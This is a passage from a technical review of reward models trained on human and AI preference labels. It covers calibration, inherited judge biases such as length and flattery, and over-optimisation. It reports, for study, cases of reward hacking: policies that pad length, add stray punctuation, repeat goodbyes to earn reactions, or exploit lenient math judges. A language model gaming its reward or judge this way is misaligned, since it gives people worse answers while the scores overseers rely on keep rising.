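The model's expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.084, or 8.4 percentage points, and it is overconfident in every bin. Its accuracy is 61.6%. Halving every score would reduce the ECE to about 0.004 without changing the accuracy. Because the measure is somewhat noisy, even a perfectly calibrated model would typically have an ECE of about 0.02 on a sample this small.

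*RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, counts every pair in both orders because the observed rate would be 100% in every bin if the preferred response always came first. The table instead puts the higher-scoring response first, which avoids the same problem and gives the same ECE.

Wu measured score gaps and didn't report an ECE, so we can't tell from the experiment whether calibration got worse. If the model trained on unswapped labels was well calibrated, halving its gaps would make it underconfident. If it was as overconfident as the model in the table, the swaps would have improved its calibration.

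As with an AI judge, good calibration on average can hide a bias. Suppose a reward model predicts a 70% chance that people will prefer the higher-scoring response in each of a group of pairs. They actually choose it 80% of the time when it is the shorter response and 60% when it is the longer one. If both cases are equally common, the average is 70% and the ECE is zero, although the model overrates long answers. A developer can detect this bias by measuring calibration separately for each case, which requires enough human labels in both.

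### Calibration in actual reward models

*RewardUQ* reports an ECE below 0.1 for reward models trained on UltraFeedback and tested on RewardBench. The smaller models gave most pairs a probability near 50% and were slightly overconfident on the rest. The ECE is low partly because the team only chose training settings that kept it below 0.05 on validation data.

In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) examined reward models on RewardBench 2, where a model has to pick the best of four responses. The more accurate models were usually better calibrated. This link was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. They suggest that a model's confidence is a poorer guide in mathematics because one small slip can make a whole answer wrong.

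*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows accuracy and calibration improving together. Across three 32-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 81.0% to 90.9%, while expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 26.7% to 10.6% to 5.2%. These calibration errors are for classifying single responses as bad, normal or good, so they aren't comparable with errors on pairs.

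Reward models with the same accuracy can differ widely in confidence. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested two 8-billion-parameter reward models that each picked the human-preferred response 83% of the time. The average score gap in favour of that response was 9.15 for one and 1.44 for the other. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, those gaps correspond to probabilities of 99.99% and 81%. An average gap doesn't determine the expected calibration error, but a model that is wrong on 17% of pairs can hardly be well calibrated if its typical prediction is close to certainty.

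Benchmarks can also make a good model look badly calibrated. If 70% of people prefer response A and the benchmark records A as correct, a reward model that gives A a 70% chance of being preferred counts as underconfident, even though that probability matches the share of people who prefer A.

None of these studies compares models that differ only in who labelled their training pairs, so they can't show whether human, AI or mixed labels give the best calibration. In theory, random labelling errors should make a reward model underconfident about people's choices, and an AI judge that always sides with the majority should make it overconfident. The closest experimental evidence is Driss and colleagues' comparison of human and Gemini labels, but the test loss they report doesn't measure calibration alone, because it also rises when the model ranks responses wrongly.

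### Which of a judge's biases can carry over

An ordinary reward model scores each response separately, without information about which one the judge read first, so it can't inherit position bias directly. If the order is random, position bias in the labels acts like random error and shrinks the gaps between scores. The bias does more harm if the order correlates with a feature of the text. For example, if a developer always lists the stronger model's answer first, labels from a judge that favours the first position will train the reward model to give higher scores to the stronger model's style.

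A reward model can easily learn length and formatting biases because these features are visible in the response itself. It can also inherit an AI labeler's self-preference through style, even though its input doesn't include who wrote each response.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark of AI judges in seven languages, measures self-preference by first calculating how much more often a judge prefers a related model's responses than people do. It then subtracts the same excess for six unrelated judges. If people prefer those responses 50% of the time, the related judge 60% and the unrelated judges 57%, the self-preference is three percentage points. Self-preference was positive for most related pairs of judge and model.

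*Beyond the Surface* (2025) lists preference leakage, where a judge favours a model trained on text written by the judge or a closely related model, among the factors connected with self-preference. A developer could cause it by having GPT-4o label responses from a small model trained to imitate GPT-4o. The labels would reward similarity to GPT-4o as well as quality.

A similar problem can affect evaluation when the same model both supplies the training labels and judges the result. In Xia and colleagues' summary experiment, Claude Haiku gave the model trained entirely on Haiku labels a win rate 4.4 points higher than GPT-6 Luna did, but it gave the model trained with pooling and only 5% Haiku labels a win rate 2.4 points lower than GPT-6 Luna did. The first model had evidently learned some preferences particular to Haiku.

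These results concern judges and language models. To show that a reward model inherits self-preference, researchers would need to train two reward models on the same responses, one with labels from a related judge and one with human labels.

### Evidence that labels pass on a bias

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) comes close to such a comparison for length, though it uses DPO and has no human labels. A model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer on average than one trained on labels that always favoured the response from the larger model. The paper suggests this is because GPT-4o's labels tend to favour longer responses. Both models trained on the same responses, so the labels probably did cause the difference, but without a human-labelled version we can't tell how much of the extra length people would have wanted.

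In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) searched the training labels for the source of several biases. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They then had it rewrite each altered answer to remove the feature, so that both versions in each pair had been through the same kind of editing. Three people judged each pair, with 100 pairs per feature.

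On average, the models' choices disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. For the four reward models, the rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness but about 15% for list formatting. The paper calls this rate "miscalibration", but it measures disagreement between choices and is unrelated to ECE.

All four reward models were trained on the same public Skywork dataset. In a sample of 2,500 of its pairs, when only one response contained a list, that response was labelled as better 65.5% of the time. The equivalent figure for jargon was 54.4%. The trained models preferred the list version in 89.5% of test pairs. Such an increase can occur even when a model learns the labels' preference rate accurately. A Bradley-Terry model that learned the 65.5% rate exactly would score the list version 0.64 higher and, with everything else equal, would choose it every time.

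The reward models' strong preference for jargon is harder to justify, because the labels were nearly balanced and the people in the test didn't share it. Across the five features, the amount of a feature correlated at 0.36 with a reward model's choices and at −0.12 with people's.

The team then added training pairs in which the response with the exaggerated feature was rejected, and trained the reward models further. Disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and RewardBench performance changed little. This shows that preference labels can alter these biases after a reward model has learned them. The result doesn't show whether people or AI judges introduced the biases, because the Skywork data combines several sources and the paper treats all the labels in it as human.

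### JudgeBiasBench

Many audits find a bias without tracing it to the labels. The broadest, Zhou and colleagues' JudgeBiasBench (March 2026), covers 12 biases in 11 AI judges and seven reward models.

The team started with 500 human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer3 for each bias. For the seven style biases, Gemini 2.0 Flash added the feature to the worse response and removed it from the better one. For gender and race, the team put an identity statement such as "I am a woman" at the start of the better response. Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked the altered pairs, and the team kept only those for which the model's choice still matched the human preference. This left between 291 and 397 pairs for each of these nine biases.

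The main measure is the flip rate, the share of originally correct choices that became wrong after the change. The other three biases involve the order of the responses or text around them, so they don't apply to reward models that score each response separately.

| Feature | Range across seven reward models | Skywork v0.2 (Llama) | Skywork V2 (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 12.5% to 38.2% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
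| Citations and authorities | 3.5% to 12.4% | 6.6% | 3.6% |
| Attractive formatting | 20.4% to 50.2% | 46.8% | 20.4% |
| Confident tone | 6.3% to 28.1% | 21.6% | 6.3% |
| Agreement or flattery | 10.5% to 20.5% | 13.6% | 13.7% |
| Emotional tone | 4.7% to 14.9% | 14.9% | 4.7% |
| Specific-looking details | 7.8% to 38.2% | 18.3% | 7.9% |
| Gender statement | 15.2% to 35.2% | 23.2% | 15.2% |
| Race statement | 18.0% to 55.0% | 24.0% | 21.1% |
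| Overall | 11.4% to 26.6% | 20.6% | 11.4% |

Across all 12 biases, general-purpose AI judges had flip rates ranging from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 35.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Judges fine-tuned for evaluation did worse than most general-purpose judges, with flip rates of 23.9% to 42.4%.

Accuracy on the original pairs doesn't predict these flip rates well. The reward model with an average gap of 1.44 had the same 83% accuracy as Skywork V2, but its overall flip rate was 23.3%, about twice Skywork V2's.

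The two Skywork models in the table are the same size and belong to the same model family, but the newer one was trained on the much larger collection that the Skywork team built with relatively few new human labels. The newer model's lower flip rates are encouraging for that approach and show that a small share of human labels doesn't necessarily produce a heavily biased reward model. But too much else changed between the two versions to isolate the effect of the human labels.

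The flip rate also includes flips caused by ordinary instability rather than bias. On Skywork V2, 288 of 3,004 choices went from right to wrong and 243 went from wrong to right. The net loss was only 1.5 points of accuracy, which fell just short of statistical significance. For the older Skywork model, the counts were 499 and 230, a net loss of 9.0 points. The newer model's improvement is therefore larger than the flip rates suggest, although opposite effects could be cancelling out across the nine features.

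The gender and race results are especially hard to interpret. An AI assistant that opens an answer with "I am a woman" is making a strange and false statement, and a reward model might lower the score for that reason alone. Comparing these scores with those for other irrelevant openings would help separate this effect from prejudice.

Judges may have other biases that nobody has identified. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search for them automatically. The model analyzed a judge's explanations for its mistakes, proposed a possible bias and rewrote wrong answers to exploit it. If the judge's error rate rose on a separate test set, the bias was counted. The method found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven judges, including a preference for unusual information, and exploiting them raised the error rate by 6.9 points on average. Any increase was enough,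 so some of these findings could be due to chance. The experiment also didn't train reward models on the judges' labels.

### Whose opinions reward models favour

Some inherited preferences concern politics and values. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) had seven open reward models score every answer to multiple-choice survey questions, converted the scores to percentages, and compared them with the answers of different groups of Americans. Most of the data dates from late 2024.

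The reward models differed considerably in how closely they matched people overall, but the order of groups from best to worst matched tended to be similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. The models most closely matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. Groups with more extreme political views were among the poorest matches.

Calibration could explain part of this pattern. A reward model with small score gaps gives every answer a similar percentage, so its results will look closest to those of whichever group is most evenly divided. If several models have small gaps, they will most closely match the same groups even if they have learned nothing about those groups' opinions. Rescaling each model's scores before the comparison would test this.

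Yang also gave the reward models two sets of questions about stereotypes, and the results varied widely. On one set, one model never chose the answer that there wasn't enough information, while another usually did. On the other set, two models favoured the stereotyped response. Telling the reward models to answer as a member of a particular group barely helped them match that group, and most matched it better without the instruction.

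The seven models have different starting points and training data, so the audit can't show which opinions came from the preference labels and which were already in the pretrained model. To check whether a reward model reflects a particular population, a developer would need preference labels from that population.

### Biases in human labels

People also favour longer responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that a rule preferring the longer response reproduces 57.1% of human choices in Arena data and 57.7% in PRISM. Longer answers often contain more useful information, so only part of this preference is bias. A reward model meant to predict people's votes should reproduce even their preference for needless length, but one meant to reward useful answers needs that bias corrected in human labels as well as AI labels.

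The evidence on whether people favor flattery is mixed. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work showing that annotators systematically reward responses that agree with the user. But in Bharadwaj and colleagues' test, people preferred the flattering version only about half the time, while the AI judges preferred it 75% to 85% of the time. The reward models' rate was close to that of people. The added flattery could be blatant, with phrases such as "your insightful question", and people may be less wary of an answer that quietly accepts a mistaken belief.

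AI judges can also defer to the person asking. When Wu told 13 models that the response they had rejected was much better and asked them to reconsider, the median switch rate was 91.4%. A labelling prompt that hints at the expected answer could therefore affect many labels.

A preference for confident answers is harder to trace to annotators. JudgeBiasBench shows that a confident tone can mislead reward models, but it doesn't measure whether annotators rewarded that tone in the training data. To find out, people would have to compare answers that have the same content but differ in confidence.

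People can also be unaware of what they chose. Wu had 50 online participants compare chatbot answers and explain some of their choices. In four trials per participant, the page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants reported only 9% of these switches, and in 21% of the trials their explanation drew on the answer they had rejected. This makes written explanations, which projects such as HelpSteer3 collect, a weaker check on whether an annotator chose carefully. It doesn't mean that 91% of human labels are wrong, because the switch came after the choice.

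### Correcting a trained reward model

The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides every score by one constant. The developer chooses the constant that best fits a held-out set of human labels. For the overconfident model in the calibration table, the constant would be about 2.

Temperature scaling leaves every ranking unchanged, so it can't remove a preference for long answers. It also makes little difference to reinforcement learning if the developer tunes the penalty τ, because halving the scores has the same effect as doubling τ. It is more useful when a developer uses the reward model's probabilities directly, for example to produce soft labels or to decide which pairs to send to people.

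A developer can correct length bias by subtracting points for length, but one correction may not suit every prompt. Suppose 70% of people prefer the short answer to a cooking question, while the reward model gives the long one a 60% chance of being preferred. Subtracting 1.25 from the long answer's score lowers that chance to 30%, which matches people's preferences. On repair instructions, 70% of people prefer the long answer, and the model already gives it a 70% chance. The same subtraction lowers that chance to 40%, so the model now incorrectly ranks the short answer higher.

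Other length corrections had a similar drawback. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, balancing the lengths in the training data and separating length from quality inside the reward model each weakened the link between length and score. Each also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer response. A better correction would vary by topic, but it would need human labels on each topic to estimate how long people want responses to be.

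Retraining on examples of the bias can make a larger difference. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o write extra wrong answers with features such as a confident tone or attractive formatting, then trained reward models to score them below the right answer. For a Llama model, the overall flip rate was 9.3%, compared with 31.2% after ordinary training. Accuracy fell from 79.8% to 77.2% on the original pairs and from 60.6% to 56.6% on JudgeBench, but rose slightly on three other benchmarks.

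The retrained model was more accurate on the altered pairs (83.7%) than on the originals (77.2%). If it had only learned to ignore the added features, they shouldn't have raised its accuracy. It may have learned to treat them as signs of a bad answer, because they always appeared on the worse response in both the added training examples and the test. Such a model could penalise a correct answer for being well formatted or justifiably confident. Testing for this would require human-labelled pairs in which the better response has the feature.

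## Errors that optimisation against the reward model exploits

A reward model can do well on a fixed test set and still give some of its highest scores to bad responses. These errors matter little while a developer only uses the scores to compare existing responses. Once the developer uses them to optimise what a language model writes, the optimisation favours responses that the reward model overrates.

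### How selection favours overrated responses

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n selection, which doesn't change the language model. The language model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one.

A response can win because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and usually both contribute. Suppose the quality q and length l of responses are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. People value q − 0.5l, so they mildly dislike extra length. The reward model's score is q + bl, where b = 1 − 1.5h and h is the share of labels that come from humans. With only AI labels, it rewards length as much as quality, and with only human labels, it matches people's preferences exactly.

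The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The average true gain from best-of-16 is therefore

1.77 × (1 − 0.5b) / √(1 + b²)

| Human share | Bonus for length (b) | Pairs ranked as people would rank them | Gain according to the reward model | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 60% | 2.50 | 0.62 |
| 20% | 0.70 | 66% | 2.16 | 0.94 |
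| 50% | 0.25 | 77% | 1.82 | 1.50 |
| 100% | −0.50 | 100% | 1.97 | 1.97 |

With no human labels, the selected response is 1.25 standard deviations better than average but also 1.25 standard deviations longer, and the extra length cancels half of the improvement. The gain in the reward model's score is four times the true gain. These numbers are only illustrative because they assume that b falls linearly as the human share rises, which nobody has shown.

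The reward model in the top row is poor, but a very accurate one can also fail. Suppose one response in 1,000 is bad but has a feature that makes the reward model score it above all the others, and the model ranks all pairs without such a response correctly. Only about 0.2% of random pairs include such a response, so accuracy is still 99.8%. Best-of-16 picks one on 1.6% of prompts, and best-of-1,000 picks one on 63%.

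Reinforcement learning can go further because it changes how often the language model writes each response. If the feature adds 5 points to the bad responses' scores and all other responses score the same, the e^(r/τ) weighting raises the bad responses' share of the output from 0.1% to 13% when the penalty strength τ is 1, and to 96% when τ is 0.5.

### When further optimisation makes responses worse

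In the length example, more selection always helps a little. Real training can pass a point where quality starts to fall.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of optimising against a reward model, using a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised against each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score kept rising.

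The team measured drift from the starting model by the KL divergence, the average log ratio between the new and old probabilities of the responses the new model writes. For best-of-n it is ln(n) − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.8 at n = 16 and 10.0 at n = 60,000, the largest value they tried. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

best-of-n: gain = d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × ln d)

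Here α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors offset that gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). The formula, fitted to results up to n = 1,000, then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

A small change to the length example gives a curve of the same shape. Suppose people value q − 0.25l², so they tolerate slightly unusual lengths but strongly dislike extreme ones, and the reward model's score is still q + l. Reinforcement learning with penalty τ raises average quality and average length by d = 1/τ each. The true gain is d × (1 − 0.25d), which peaks at 1.0 when d = 2, returns to zero at d = 4 and is negative after that, while the reward model's score rises by 2d throughout. Reducing the length bonus from 1 to 0.7 would roughly double the peak and move it to a larger d.

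Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the proxy's errors on unfamiliar responses. Ordinary random error in the scores only slows the rise in true quality. For example, if true quality has a variance of 1 and the scoring errors are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 0.5, true quality rises by two-thirds of any increase in score.

Gao and colleagues found that, for a proxy of fixed size, more training labels gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Training four times on the same labels didn't change the gold score, whereas four times as many labels raised it substantially. This favours AI labels, because a developer can afford many more of them. But the gold model both supplied the labels and judged the results, so every label was correct by definition. Gao and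 colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, which a biased AI judge would introduce.

They also found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out labels are equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size and amount of training data. If this also held for mixed labels, a developer could compare mixtures by their loss on human labels and skip the expensive optimisation runs. It may not hold, because too little data and a biased judge could produce equal losses but very different errors on extreme responses.

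Later work has mostly kept the simulated design. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses a gold reward model to evaluate its trained models. Research on AI judges that score responses during training, with no reward model in between, has found similar weaknesses. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning easily exploits AI judges that grade mathematics answers without being given examples. The judges accepted ordinary wrong solutions, so the trained models didn't need elaborate tricks.

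Such judges are now widely used. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 judges its own responses against written criteria, and Kimi K3 learns from an AI agent that writes the criteria and ranks responses in a tournament. Separately trained Bradley-Terry reward models are still the default elsewhere.

### Human and AI labels compared under optimisation

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) came closest to plotting over-optimisation curves for different kinds of label. They collected human labels on 10,000 pairs of responses from a 7-billion-parameter model. They also labelled the same kind of data with a single GPT-4 prompt, and with a pool of 13 simulated annotators whose choices they reversed 25% of the time to imitate human inconsistency.

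Win rates rose and then fell as optimisation continued, both with human labels and with noisy simulated labels. They did not fall with labels from a single GPT-4 prompt. The kind of judge also differed between the curves. People judged the models trained on human labels, and GPT-4 judged the models trained on its own labels. If the reward model learned GPT-4's preference for long answers, GPT-4 would count the resulting long answers as improvements. The lack of a decline therefore doesn't show that GPT-4's labels prevent over-optimisation.

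The team also had people judge selected models from all three groups against an older OpenAI model, Davinci003.

| Training | Win rate according to people |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, human labels | 55% |
| Best-of-16, human labels | 51% |
| Reinforcement learning, single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Starting model | 44% |
| Reinforcement learning, noisy simulated labels | 43% |

Human labels did best, although their five-point lead over GPT-4's labels is only about two standard errors. The noisy labels gave no improvement. Under Chowdhury and colleagues' formula for random errors, 10,000 labels with 25% reversed are equivalent to about 2,500 clean ones. Gao and colleagues' reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than roughly that number.

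Dubois and colleagues suspect that inconsistency among annotators partly causes the decline with human labels. On their measure of variability, people scored 0.35 and the GPT-4 prompt 0.10. This complicates the case for a higher human share, because although human labels remove the judge's systematic bias, a small, noisy set of them leaves random errors in the reward model that optimisation can also exploit. A large set of consistent AI labels instead leaves the judge's systematic bias in the reward model. The best mixture under optimisation may therefore depend more on the number of human labels than on their share, as it does for the correction methods.

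Lee and colleagues' study of summaries and dialogue is the clearest case of optimising language models against reward models trained on human, AI and mixed labels and then having people judge the results. Win rates were broadly similar, but the way the researchers chose a version of the language model from each training run limits what this shows about exploitable errors. They took four versions with high reward scores, had an AI judge compare them with the starting model, and read a dozen examples before choosing one. This procedure tends to discard versions that have over-optimised the reward, so the study can't show whether reward models trained on one kind of label would have failed sooner.

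Both kinds of label led to longer summaries, which averaged 161 characters after training on human labels and 164 after training on AI labels, up from 132 for the starting model. Adjusting for length cut the win rate over the starting model from 73% to 61% for human labels and from 71% to 59% for AI labels, so about half of the apparent advantage in each case was associated with the extra length. Both trained models also added stray punctuation. The team suspected that this exploited the reward model, and removed the punctuation before people saw the summaries. *AutoRule* (2025) cites a result in which reinforcement learning that rewarded only length performed about as well as training with a learned reward model.

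The recent experiments on mixtures do not include this kind of test. Driss and colleagues compared human, Gemini and mixed labels by the reward model's loss on held-out votes. They also checked whether the language models with the highest average reward are the ones people rank highest. Training a model with reinforcement learning to raise its average reward relies on a similar assumption. For a reward model trained without weights, the rank correlation with the order from Arena's votes was 0.54. Choosing the training weights to improve this ranking raised it to 0.63. When the team repeated the test with nine other groups of language models held out, the correlations were much higher, with a median of 0.83 without weights and 0.95 with them. But the check covers only responses from existing models, none of which were trained against the reward model being tested.

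*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) used best-of-n to study label placement. It compared methods of choosing which pairs to label from Anthropic's data, then had each resulting reward model pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two independent reward models scored the picks. The proposed method beat the alternatives at the same number of labels, so placement can affect how well a reward model selects responses as well as its test accuracy. But choosing among eight responses is very mild optimisation, and the two scoring models may share biases with the reward models under test.

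No published experiment appears to have varied the share of human labels on a fixed set of pairs, optimised hard against each resulting reward model, and had people judge the outputs at several points during optimisation. Any claim that a particular share prevents over-optimisation is therefore extrapolated from reward model accuracy, simulations, or results with all-human or all-AI labels.

### Biases that grow over repeated rounds

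Developers often repeat the process. The language model writes new responses, a reward model or judge labels them, and training on those labels produces the next version. If the labels favour some feature, each version starts with more of it than the last.

In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) followed a 7-billion-parameter model through four such rounds. They began with DPO on 10,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, which the paper describes as human preference data, although its labels came from AI. In each round, the model answered 5,000 new prompts, and they chose the better answer using either a separate reward model or the model's own DPO score.

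| Model | Average answer length (characters) | Win rate against GPT-4, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| After initial DPO | 1,409 | 9.9% |
| After four rounds, separate reward model | 1,709 | 13.1% |
| After four rounds, own DPO score | 2,412 | 14.2% |
| After four rounds, feature preservation | 1,187 | 15.2% |

Answers became 21% longer with the separate reward model and 71% longer when the model labelled its own answers. GPT-4, as judge, rated both models as better than before even after adjustment for length. Over the same rounds, however, both models became worse at choosing the more harmless and more honest answer on a test with human labels, a decline that a developer would have missed by following only the steadily improving win rate.

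The team also had GPT-4o name the most prominent feature of each answer, such as clarity or vividness. Both ordinary methods shifted the mix of features away from the initial model's. The team's own method, feature preservation, estimates which features decided the original preferences and keeps their proportions fixed by adding matching instructions to the prompts. With this method, the answers stayed short and the model's accuracy on harmlessness rose from 47% to 73%. Two direct corrections for length reduced the average much less, from 1,709 characters to 1,689 and 1,613. Feature preservation prevents new drift, but it also preserves any bias in the original labels, because those labels define the proportions to keep.

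Kim and colleagues used no new human labels in any round, so the experiment doesn't show how many it would take to stop the drift. Optimisation can also exploit human signals, especially when they are a by-product of something else. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained partly to earn "love" reactions from its users. Users had often reacted this way to messages with warm goodbyes, and the share of responses containing a goodbye rose from 0.7% to 2.0% with a moderate weight on the reactions and to 2.8% with an aggressive one. The chatbot trained with the aggressive weight sometimes repeated its goodbyes. A reaction to a friendly message is a poor measure of whether the answer was useful.

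### Fresh labels on the trained model's own outputs

The most direct remedy is to label the trained model's current responses and retrain the reward model on those labels. Labels on the original responses can't correct a mistake about a style that doesn't appear in those responses.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this over four rounds with a small language model and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human labellers. Each round added labels on the latest model's responses to 1,000 instructions. After the first round, heavy optimisation drove the gold score below zero. By the fourth, the gold score stayed positive at the same amount of drift, and the proxy's scores were much closer to the gold model's.

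Training each reward model on all the labels so far worked best. Using only the newest labels also gave a large improvement over the first round, with the same number of labels. The benefit therefore comes partly from which responses are labelled and partly from having more labels. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

A simple extension of Gao and colleagues' formula predicts these diminishing returns. If each of k rounds covers an equal part of the total drift d, the final gold score is βd ln(k) higher than with one round. Going from one round to four adds 1.39βd, and doubling to eight adds only another 0.69βd. The α term doesn't change, so in this model fresh labels can't recover the effort wasted on random scoring error.

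The model each round starts from also matters. Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by returning to the original language model each time and training it against the improved reward model. When they continued from the previous round's model, it often couldn't recover from earlier over-optimisation, even with a better reward model. Resetting gives up some of the progress a longer run might make.

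The gold model in this experiment is always right, so the results apply most directly to fresh human labels. Fresh labels from a biased AI judge would bring the reward model closer to the judge. In the length example, b would settle at 1 no matter how many rounds the developer ran. Lee and colleagues tested the limiting case, in which an AI judge scores every response during reinforcement learning and there is no reward model to go out of date. People preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time (56% after adjusting for length) over summaries from a model trained with an ordinary reward model, which had learned from the labels of a judge of the same size. Up-to-date AI judgements worked better than outdated ones, but the experiment didn't test whether the judge's own biases grew.

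Fresh labels are a natural place to spend a small human budget. Wolf and colleagues' experiment used about 4,000 labels over four rounds, which would cost $4,000 to $40,000 at the prices Lambert gives. If people label only the new responses and an AI labels the old ones, the human share is low overall but very high on the responses that optimisation produces. Lee and colleagues suggest a similar plan but didn't test it. They would use AI labels for a first stage of training, then human labels on that model's outputs for a second. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) updates the language model after every 64 choices between the model's own responses. It uses a simulator to make these choices, and the same schedule would be hard to organise with real annotators.

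### Several judges or reward models instead of one

Another remedy is to combine scores from several reward models, in the hope that they won't all overrate the same response. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested this with Gao and colleagues' design. Cautious methods, such as using the lowest score, reduced over-optimisation both with clean labels and with a quarter of the labels reversed. Wolf and colleagues found a smaller benefit when they combined the reward models from successive rounds. Averaging the scores of their smallest models did no better than using the latest model alone, but with larger models, averaging or taking the lowest score worked nearly as well as retraining on all the labels.

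In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tested combinations of AI judges that reward a language model directly. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions, using judges that scored each answer against a list of criteria. Training with each of five judges alone raised the model's score on a medical benchmark from 0.257 to between 0.296 and 0.339. Averaging the ratings of DeepSeek-V3.1 and a small Gemini model gave 0.307, lower than the 0.338 from DeepSeek alone.

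The combination improved when the team ignored answers on which the judges strongly disagreed. If one judge rates an answer 5 out of 5 and the other rates it 2, the method replaces the answer's reward with the average for that prompt, so the answer has no effect on training. Discarding about 5% of answers this way raised the score from 0.307 to 0.347. A different pair of judges, with more weight given to whichever was more certain, reached 0.364. On a science test, the best combination scored 0.412 and the best single judge scored 0.406, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

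The medical result is less reliable than it looks. The team chose the disagreement threshold using 1,000 questions from the same benchmark. Discarding 9%, 5% and 2% of answers gave scores of 0.301, 0.330 and 0.273 on those questions, compared with 0.314 for discarding none. Such large differences from small changes suggest that results vary a lot between training runs. One of the training judges, GPT-4o mini, also graded the benchmark, although a judge from another company ranked the best combination first as well.

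Disagreement can't reveal a bias that the judges share. If both give a padded answer 5 out of 5, the answer earns the full reward. The judges here clearly shared a bias towards length. The untrained model's answers averaged 1,610 characters. Training with a single judge raised the average to between 3,016 and 4,742 for the judges whose lengths the team reports. With the most extreme judge, 97% of answers reached the length limit, and the model scored below the untrained one on that version of the test. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves shared biases in place, and that it may discard an answer because one judge correctly flagged a danger the other missed. Those answers would be good candidates for human labels, as in RLTHF, but people would also have to check some answers on which the judges agree.

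The same limit applies to reward models trained on one set of AI labels. If four such models give length bonuses of 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2, their average bonus is 1.0, so best-of-16 still achieves a true gain of only 0.62.

### Limits on drift from the starting model

A developer can also keep the language model from drifting far enough to reach the worst errors. The usual penalty on drift, τ, does this, but it doesn't make the reward model more accurate. Gao and colleagues found that at a given amount of drift, the gold score was the same with and without the penalty. The penalty acted like stopping training early, though they caution that other training settings might give a different result.

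Any limit on drift also blocks improvements that people would want. A penalty on one known bias is more selective. In the medical experiment, penalising length during training with GPT-4o mini as the judge reduced the average answer from 3,869 to 1,815 characters, and the score on the 1,000-question test rose from 0.296 to 0.314. But the developer has to know about the bias beforehand, and Kim and colleagues' results show that a length penalty can have almost no effect.

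Human comparisons can show when to stop training, but the reward model's score can't, because it usually keeps rising after quality has peaked. With 1,000 human comparisons at each of several points in training, a developer could estimate the win rate over the starting model to within about three percentage points and keep the best version. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds a more specific check by measuring, every 50 training steps, how often the proxy and gold reward models agree about the language model's current outputs. If people took the place of the gold model, a falling agreement rate would suggest that the reward model is becoming less accurate on those outputs, possibly before the win rate drops.
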